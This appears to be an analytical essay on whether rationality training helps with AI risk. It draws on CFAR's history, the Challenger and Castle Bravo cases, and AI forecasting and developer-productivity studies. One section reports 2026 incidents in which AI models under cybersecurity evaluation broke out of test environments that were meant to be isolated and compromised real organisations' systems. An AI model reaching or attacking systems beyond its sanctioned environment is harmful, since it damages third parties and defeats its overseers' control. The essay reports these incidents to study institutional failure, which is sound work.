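### Rationality as preparation for thinking about AI

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky started and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013) explains to general readers why machines might become far more intelligent than people and what to do about it. The book opens by stating that machines will surpass human intelligence this century, but it does not discuss what intelligence means until the seventh chapter. Most of the earlier chapters are about rationality.

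In the second chapter, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, Muehlhauser says he takes the problems of superhuman AI seriously mainly because of his understanding of rationality. He tells readers who already value critical thinking that its rules of thumb, such as not trusting authority too much, are only a beginning. He wants them to learn logic, probability theory and decision theory, which define exactly what counts as a mistake in a belief or a choice.

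The sixth chapter, *Not Built to Think About AI*, applies this to AI. People have met superhuman machines only in fiction, so their intuitions come from films such as *The Terminator*, in which robots hunt humans and a few heroes fight back. Film-makers need a fight that either side could win, but a real machine that saw people as an obstacle would have no reason to give them a chance. It might release an engineered virus everywhere at once. Even readers who know the film is irrelevant may start from it and adjust too little. Muehlhauser adds that people who admire intelligence may expect an intelligent machine to be kind.

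He also says that people feel no more driven to prevent 100,000 deaths than to prevent 100. Psychologists call this tendency scope neglect. In one study of it, three groups said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people feel the same way about human lives, they will put too little effort into preventing the largest disasters.

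Muehlhauser's examples mostly explain why people might worry too little about AI. As with Yudkowsky's examples, a sceptic could use some of the same biases to explain why others worry too much. People have to argue about AI itself to decide which view is right.

*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion*, the fifth chapter, recommends two habits. One is to "consider the opposite" by asking why a first judgement might be wrong. Muehlhauser quotes Larrick's conclusion that this has reduced overconfidence, hindsight bias and anchoring. The other is to notice an intuitive answer and check it. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people say that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents for the ball and $1.05 for the bat.

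Muehlhauser expects people who want to find the truth to spend thousands of hours on rationality skills. He says they may then even be able to steer through an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. He cites research for the individual techniques, but only hopes that better habits will lead to safe AI.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to teach these skills in person. By its own account, it was first active from 2012 to 2020 and played a significant role in forming the rationality and AI safety communities (CFAR, 2025). It ran about sixty retreats of four days or more. The classes taught techniques such as trigger-action plans, which tie a useful action to a specific cue, and double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds.

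AI was a major reason for this work. Anna Salamon, who often ran CFAR, wrote in a December 2025 post for the organisation that she had taken it on at Yudkowsky's suggestion. She wanted to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less cut off from those around them. In public, though, CFAR had been "cause-neutral", meaning it did not favour one use of rationality over others.

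That changed in December 2016, when Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. She argued that the field was held back less by a shortage of supporters than by its "collective epistemology", or how well people in the field formed beliefs together. CFAR would therefore focus on AI researchers and students, effective altruists who were choosing careers, and people with a serious interest in how thinking works. Zolayvar (2016) put the change up for discussion in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, and Salamon suggested the phrase "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say what she meant.

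The announcement described the approach as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that CFAR would help people form accurate beliefs instead of spreading a message. A reader pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so nobody should want to boost them. The reader's more serious objection was that the Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. This matters for rare disasters, because a forecaster who took one seriously can score almost the same as one who dismissed it. If the disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98, and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores almost exactly 1. The gap is only 0.02, compared with 0.11 between people who said 50% and 40%.

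The reader preferred the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*p*) for a person who gave probability *p* to what happened. It gives the 1% forecaster 4.6 and the one-in-a-million forecaster 13.8, while the people who said 50% and 40% get 0.69 and 0.92. Training people to improve their Brier scores might teach them little about the very small probabilities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

Other readers objected to the new focus itself. One thought that an organisation committed to AI safety would put more pressure on people to accept that the cause was important, when they should think it through for themselves. This reader would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. Another had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work they doubted. A reader of the mission statement, which CFAR published around the same time, asked for evidence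 that the people it trained were unusually well placed to help the world.

Salamon's later account supports some of these worries. She wrote in 2025 that she had been scared about AI risk all the time, and had judged workshop guests mainly by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate money or spread the community's culture. Most donations to CFAR before 2020 came from people concerned about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. An organisation with such donors can satisfy them by supplying recruits, even if its lessons don't improve anyone's reasoning.

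After about five quiet years, CFAR announced two new workshops, for November 2025 and January 2026, with standard fees of $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. About two thirds of the material came from the old courses. But Salamon wrote that the new organisation does not plan its work around any goal for AI, including recruiting people for AI safety or influencing AI policy. She wants participants to test techniques against their own judgement, partly because people who get used to deferring to instructors may later defer to a cult leader. She also acknowledged that randomised trials had not verified most of the material.

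When the workshops returned, Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, publicly advised people not to attend, because he believed that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first. He added that for more than 95% of participants, this did not seem to have been a problem. In June 2026, CFAR announced another workshop, for 30 September to 4 October. CFAR was the best-known attempt to train people in rationality for the sake of AI safety, and it has dropped that purpose, though no experiment had shown that the training failed.

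### Wisdom, institutions and time

Other writers on existential risk kept Sagan's broader contrast between power and wisdom. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has outgrown its self-control, and he wants humanity to develop patience and prudence as a civilization. He recommends stronger international institutions and, once the worst dangers have passed, a long period of reflection on what future to aim for.

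The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He argues that people cannot learn to manage nuclear weapons or superhuman AI by trial and error, as they did with fire and cars, so he wants researchers to solve safety problems in advance. Institutions and research both need people who reason well, but debiasing is a small part of what either Tegmark or Ord recommends. An experiment on a reasoning course would provide little evidence of whether humanity was becoming wiser in Ord's sense.

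Yudkowsky's main recommendation has also changed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. They compare today's AI developers to alchemists, who lacked the science to understand what they were doing. The comparison is mainly about ignorance, since an unbiased alchemist would still not have known any chemistry, though he might have admitted this sooner.

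People who publicly called for pacing AI development in 2026 similarly asked for time more than for better reasoners. One argument for more time is that decisions may soon arrive faster than people can handle them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, so that people would have to make many important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

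More time might also reduce bias. In experiments that Yudkowsky cites in his chapter, anchoring was stronger when people had to answer quickly or keep something else in mind. Time pressure also made people more likely to assume that a technology with large benefits must have small risks. A slower schedule would relieve that pressure for everyone, including people who would never take a course. But these experiments measured answers to single questions, so they are weak evidence that adding months to an AI project would reduce bias. The extra months would help only if people used them to look for mistakes.

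### Doubts within the movement

Soon after LessWrong began, Scott Alexander, one of its best-known writers, questioned the practical value of advanced rationality training in "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" (2009). He accepted that ordinary good reasoning is useful but saw little sign that the more advanced techniques made people successful. He found no tendency for successful people in history to have studied them formally. He guessed that the correlation between such skills and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, differences in skill would account for 1% of the variation in success, since the share is the square of the correlation.

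Muehlhauser similarly concedes in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* that some people he knows would be more likely to achieve their goals if they spent less time on rationality and more on their social skills. Both points are about ordinary life. Someone might gain nothing from training at work or at home and still make one better decision about a dangerous technology, but such decisions are so rare that it would be very hard to tell whether the training had helped.

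Others in AI safety think the effort should go to technical research or regulation instead. A reliable test for dangerous behaviour in AI systems would protect the public even if the developers were overconfident, provided they had to act on the results. A law can impose that duty on companies whose managers would never attend a rationality workshop. The donors who paid CFAR to find recruits for MIRI were, in effect, supporting technical research too.

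Supporters of training can reply that people still have to choose which research to fund, accept unwelcome test results and write the laws. If Salamon was right in 2016 that poor collective thinking held AI safety back more than a lack of supporters, helping existing researchers think better could be worth more than hiring another. But money and time spent on a course can't also go to a researcher or a regulator, so the course has to prevent more harm than they would, not just have some effect.

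## Case reports of misjudgement by the people in charge of powerful technology

Whether a reasoning course could prevent more harm than a regulator or a safety researcher depends on why people in charge of dangerous technology make mistakes. Accident inquiries and company disclosures describe these mistakes in the most detail, but readers of the same documents still disagree about whether bias, ignorance or pressure caused them.

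### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and rubber stiffens in the cold.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, gas had got past the first O-ring in two joints. Someone on the call objected that a joint had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

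The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage. Those flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. A pattern appears once the undamaged flights are included:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
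| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 20 warm ones (15%). Temperature looks unimportant if only the damaged flights are considered, because four were cold and three were warm. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line between cold and warm after seeing the data.

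Confirmation bias from the managers' wish to launch can't fully explain the mistake, because the engineers who wanted to stop the launch also argued mainly from flights that had damage. People investigating a fault naturally look at the times it happened and forget the times it didn't. Training could target that mistake, and researchers later used a case modelled on this decision in a training trial.

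Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, argued that one graph of O-ring damage against temperature would have stopped the Challenger launch. By one count, only one of the engineers' 13 charts related the two. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, and three co-authors reply that the engineers did not know the temperatures for all the earlier flights and had tried to get them (Robison et al., 2002). They also object that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64°F but the O-rings were at a calculated 53°F.

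Boisjoly had his own reputation to defend, but he had told the Commission much the same in 1986. When people on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back. So part of the problem for the engineers was that they lacked knowledge. Someone in the shuttle program could have found the temperatures, because investigators compiled them soon after the accident.

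Before a normal flight, the contractor had to show that its boosters were ready, but Boisjoly testified that the engineers that night had to prove the boosters were not ready. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by their advice but would not launch against it. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later told the Presidential Commission that they had tried to find a way to prove the motor would fail, and couldn't.

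Requiring proof of danger instead of proof of safety can reverse a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. An engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 10% can't prove that the launch is safe or that it will fail. NASA would therefore keep the shuttle on the ground if it required proof of safety, but launch it if it required proof of danger.

The senior officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had advised against launching or that they still objected. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

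### How NASA came to accept the damage

NASA had evidence of a problem with the space shuttle's booster joint years before the Challenger accident in 1986. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. NASA engineers objected in memos in 1978 and 1979, and in the second they called the position of Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found no reply.

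On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring, although the designers had expected no damage. By 1984, the official analysis put the worst possible damage at 0.090 inches. Managers accepted this because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test. In April 1985, a ring in the nozzle joint, a different part of the booster, lost 0.171 inches. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, but the booster manager waived it six times in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people think the next flight was less risky.

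The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought the Challenger disaster was a case of misconduct, but the original documents changed her mind (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine). *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) argues that the managers broke no rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance. When a booster came back damaged, engineers looked for a local cause, such as a hole in the joint's putty, fixed it and classed the remaining risk as acceptable. Most flights then came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgement. The next time they found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

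People outside the booster group could hardly see the trend. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior managers relied on short briefings from the people who worked on each one. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis raised low temperature as a concern, but by the time it reached the top level of review, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

Distance caused similar trouble on the night before the launch, when 34 people conferred from three sites linked only by telephone. After the private discussion, the people at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that some of the others expected the launch to be called off.

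Vaughan worked from more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. They are strong evidence that managers did not weigh the astronauts' lives against the schedule, but weaker evidence that the managers reasoned well, since people can follow every rule and still judge evidence in the way that suits their deadlines. Vaughan thinks concern about cost and schedule shaped what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed the risks, which is close to what a psychologist would call bias.

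The two explanations differ more in the remedies they imply. If the fault lay mainly with individuals, NASA could have trained or replaced them, but if Vaughan is right, their replacements would have inherited the same deadlines, short briefings and definition of acceptable damage. In 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the crew of seven died when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. The investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger. This suggests that the problem did not depend on who was in charge in 1986, though a bias that most people share would also have persisted after a change of staff.

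Organisational pressure and poor communication probably explain the launch best. The faulty comparison mattered because it weakened the engineers' argument just when they had to prove the danger. Better statistics might also have met resistance. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Castle Bravo

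On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the designers' predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT equivalent), while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

Castle Bravo was the only American nuclear test that caused immediate harm to civilians. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation and that the authorities had to evacuate three atolls.

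The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, whose behaviour the designers knew. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that the other 60%, lithium-7, would add almost nothing, but fast neutrons split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leave a neutron free to cause more reactions. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* calls the result a "tritium bonus".

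Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who worked on the test, later recalled that his colleagues had missed this reaction when they measured how lithium behaves. The best explanation for the misjudgement is therefore that the designers lacked knowledge. They could not have discovered the reaction by examining their own reasoning, and they had no obvious motive to underestimate the power of a bomb they wanted to be powerful.

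The designers may still have been too sure of their estimate. They could have set an upper limit by treating all the lithium as active, which would have given 2.5 times as much active fuel. Multiplying the predicted 6 megatons by 2.5 gives 15, the actual yield. The exact match is partly luck, because yield does not rise in proportion to fuel. The designers also thought they had good reason to ignore lithium-7. But even a rough upper limit would have been a reason to move more people away beforehand. It might not have been enough, since forecasters also expected the high-altitude winds to carry the fallout away.

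### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist working on the bomb, soon concluded that this was almost impossible. A detailed version of the argument, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs exploded.

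A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they thought likely, and still found that the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter. At its narrowest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, at a temperature no bomb then under consideration could have produced.

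The physicists who calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right, and they had guarded against the kind of mistake that the designers of Castle Bravo made. They had assumed a very high rate for nitrogen reactions, so an undiscovered one would probably not have changed their answer. The designers of Castle Bravo had assumed that lithium-7 would barely react, so an undiscovered reaction could only increase the yield.

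The physicists knew enough to justify claiming that a spreading fire was very unlikely, but not enough to justify precise odds. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her they would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. A calculation like this one could not have produced such a number. The figure of 1.6 compares two flows of energy, and turning it into odds requires a judgement about how likely the whole argument is to be wrong, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. The physicists who made the calculation were more careful, and called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments.

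In *The Precipice*, Ord compares the two calculations and notes that the physicists got one right and one wrong. He thinks that record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that the atmosphere had a 50% chance of catching fire. Two calculations are too few to measure anyone's reliability, and the one about the atmosphere was the more cautious. But both depended on reactions that physicists had not fully measured, and a mistake about the atmosphere, unlike the one they made, would have left no one alive to correct it.

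### AI evaluations that were not isolated

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had reached real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Staff at both companies had believed that the test systems were isolated from real ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that affected three organisations. Anthropic ran the evaluations with an outside firm, Irregular. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) adds that the targets were supposed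 to be fictional.

Someone could have checked the isolation with little effort by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. When two companies share a task, each can easily assume that the other has made such a check. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, which it began doing after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed a similar failure. The best explanation is that staff lacked knowledge that a routine check would have supplied. They may also have been overconfident about the isolation, but a misunderstanding between two companies is not in itself evidence of bias.

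OpenAI's failure affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the controls meant to isolate its tests failed and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that OpenAI's product safeguards would have detected the incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had a suitable check and did not use it in these tests, perhaps because staff trusted the isolation.

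Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its test environments were not secure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an outside assessment by a security research firm, points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

The missed warnings resemble the early O-ring damage, but they could have different causes. Bias would be a good explanation if staff saw a warning and explained it away, but the fault was organisational if the warning never reached anyone who could stop the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page independent analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Warnings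 from weeks before the breach fall largely outside that period, so the analysis can't settle why nobody acted on them. The gaps that IANS describes make an organisational explanation more likely but don't rule out bias.

Both companies responded mainly by changing their procedures. OpenAI planned stronger network protections, regular automated security tests, better alerts and a central process for handling incidents. Anthropic tightened its controls on evaluations and monitoring, and encouraged other developers to review their own tests. These changes would help even if staff were still as likely to trust a faulty test environment. Experts at IANS thought OpenAI's report left open what standards the whole industry should adopt.

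### Why disasters alone cannot show how often bias is to blame

Biased reasoning can be common in disasters without making them more likely. Suppose investigators find it in six of ten disasters, and also in 600 of 1,000 similar decisions that turned out well. Then about 1% of the 606 biased decisions ended in disaster, the same rate as for the 404 others.

The conclusion would change if they had found biased reasoning in only 200 of the successful decisions. About 2.9% of the biased decisions would then have ended in disaster, compared with 0.5% of the others, or roughly six times the risk. The ten disaster reports are identical in both examples, so someone who studies only disasters can't tell the two apart. The managers made the same mistake when they compared only the damaged flights.

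Anthropic's review came closer to a fair comparison because it covered every run in its sample, not just those that had gone wrong. It found about one incident per 47,000 runs. This figure doesn't measure the rate of human error, because it leaves out cases where staff wrongly believed that a test was isolated but no harm followed. The three incidents may also share a single cause.

Hindsight distorts investigators' reports. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Similarly, Vaughan notes that signs of damage at NASA that looked unmistakable after the accident had seemed weak, mixed or routine to the engineers at the time.

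Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks argues that to prevent the Challenger accident without knowing what would fail, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings. It had other warnings to consider, including one from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. If ice had destroyed the shuttle, investigators would probably have concentrated on Rockwell's warning, and few people would have heard of the missing graph.

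Hindsight also makes a bad outcome look inevitable. A later statistical analysis of the earlier flights estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. If it was close to 13%, the joints were likely to hold. If they had held, the managers would have reasoned just as badly, but the launch would have been counted as another success, and later managers might have used it as evidence that cold weather was safe.

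Vaughan reduced the effect of hindsight by working from documents written before the accident, though she still chose the case because of how it ended. A better study would give reviewers the records of many decisions, good and bad, and hide the outcomes until they had judged the reasoning. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether biased reasoning is more common before disasters than before successes.

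## How accurately experts and developers judge AI

People who make forecasts about AI, or estimate how much it speeds up their own work, do so before the result is known, unlike accident investigators. This makes their judgements easier to score fairly, but most forecasts about AI cannot be scored yet because they concern future dates.

### One future, two dates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks about the arrival of very capable AI in two ways. Some researchers get a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts (2022) defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get one about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human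 workers. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation therefore cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers' answers put full automation decades later. The dates below are the years by which each group as a whole gave the milestone a 50% chance.

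| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. The last row comes from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on it, says the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large. The gap has nearly halved since 2022. It was there from the start. In 2016 the forecast for every task was 2061, while the median researcher in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put a 50% chance of full automation 100 years away.

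Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers, and both concern what machines could do, not when employers would use them. They therefore leave out the small delays that the forum post *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests could come from cost, law and people's preference for human workers. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers expect AI that does everything better than people to sit unused for several generations, and they probably don't. The researchers who got the occupations question had first been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

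This gap is some of the clearest evidence of bias among AI researchers, because their answers can be checked against logic now, without waiting until 2042. Ignorance about AI can't explain the gap either, since it would make both groups unsure but wouldn't make one randomly chosen group answer 56 years later than the other. Some researchers may have read "any occupation" to include jobs that they think only a person can hold, such as priest, which would be a difference in meaning and not an error. But that reading would have to be very common to move the date that far.

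The gap doesn't show which date is wrong, so a researcher who noticed the inconsistency could fix it by moving either date closer to the other. A government deciding in 2024 how long it had to prepare faced a choice between 18 years and 74.

A subtler change in wording also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates.

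Answers to questions about extinction have been more stable than answers about dates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers in 2023 answered four versions of a question about human extinction or something comparable, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 data, the median on the general version was 10%, and across three versions 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. This stability shows that the wording did not decide the result, which can't be said of the dates, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

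The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find people to invite.

### Faster in their own estimation

In a 2025 trial, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared software developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measured completion times. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks they meant to do on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

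Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Specialists' predictions were no better, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect and off by more than 20 percentage points.

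The developers' belief after the trial is more troubling than their forecast. The difficulty of predicting a new tool's effect might explain the forecast's 43-point error, but after months of experience their estimate had moved only four points towards the truth. Their feedback was poor because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. They could see how long a task had taken but had to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise. Perhaps work that feels easier also seems quicker. The trial can't show whether that explains the mistake, but it does show that experience alone did not correct it.

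METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains that people cite the 18% figure as proof of a productivity gain of that size, which METR never claimed.

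METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks, makes no difference to the others, and all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving drops to 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation further, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

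So the trial did not test the claims that most needed checking. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. That estimate may be right, but developers in the first trial made the same kind of estimate and were wrong. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose for themselves, and assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

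### How forecasters scored

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs studies in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting contests, answer the same questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought 169 of them together between June and October 2022. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

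The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than both specialists and superforecasters had expected on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The specialists had given results that good probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

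The specialists' figures look worse than they are, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see one result in four land in the top quarter of their expected range. The superforecasters' figures are more surprising. If the three results were unrelated, a calibrated forecaster would see all of them land in the top fifth less than 1% of the time. But the same few language models took all three tests, so the misses were not independent, just as the misses of the seven engineers who judged one embankment were not.

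A fourth question was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The comparison may not carry over to the risk of extinction. In the same tournament, the superforecasters had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the specialists had put it at 3%. Someone who underrated AI's mathematical ability may well have underrated its dangers too. But while forecasting exam scores requires knowing how fast models improve, forecasting extinction also requires predicting how people would respond to the danger, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

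FRI found another underestimate when it questioned 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about AI and epidemics. Most of the experts thought AI would not match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030. A model had already done so in early 2025, before FRI published the study that July. Safeguards timed to that forecast would have come about five years late, although doing well on the test does not mean that AI could start an epidemic.

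The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median panelist saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that agreement is reached, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, superforecasters had expected progress later than experts did, though the participants and the question have both changed since then.

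Forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored yet, but FRI has compared its panel's shorter-term forecasts with recent results. It concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If that holds up, specialists will have underestimated AI in 2022, in the biosecurity study and again in 2026.

Reports of forecasts can introduce mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) once wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader noticed that the experts had answered a different question. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected wording is that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to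 disagree. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about another FRI summary, on when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

### Promises that came too early

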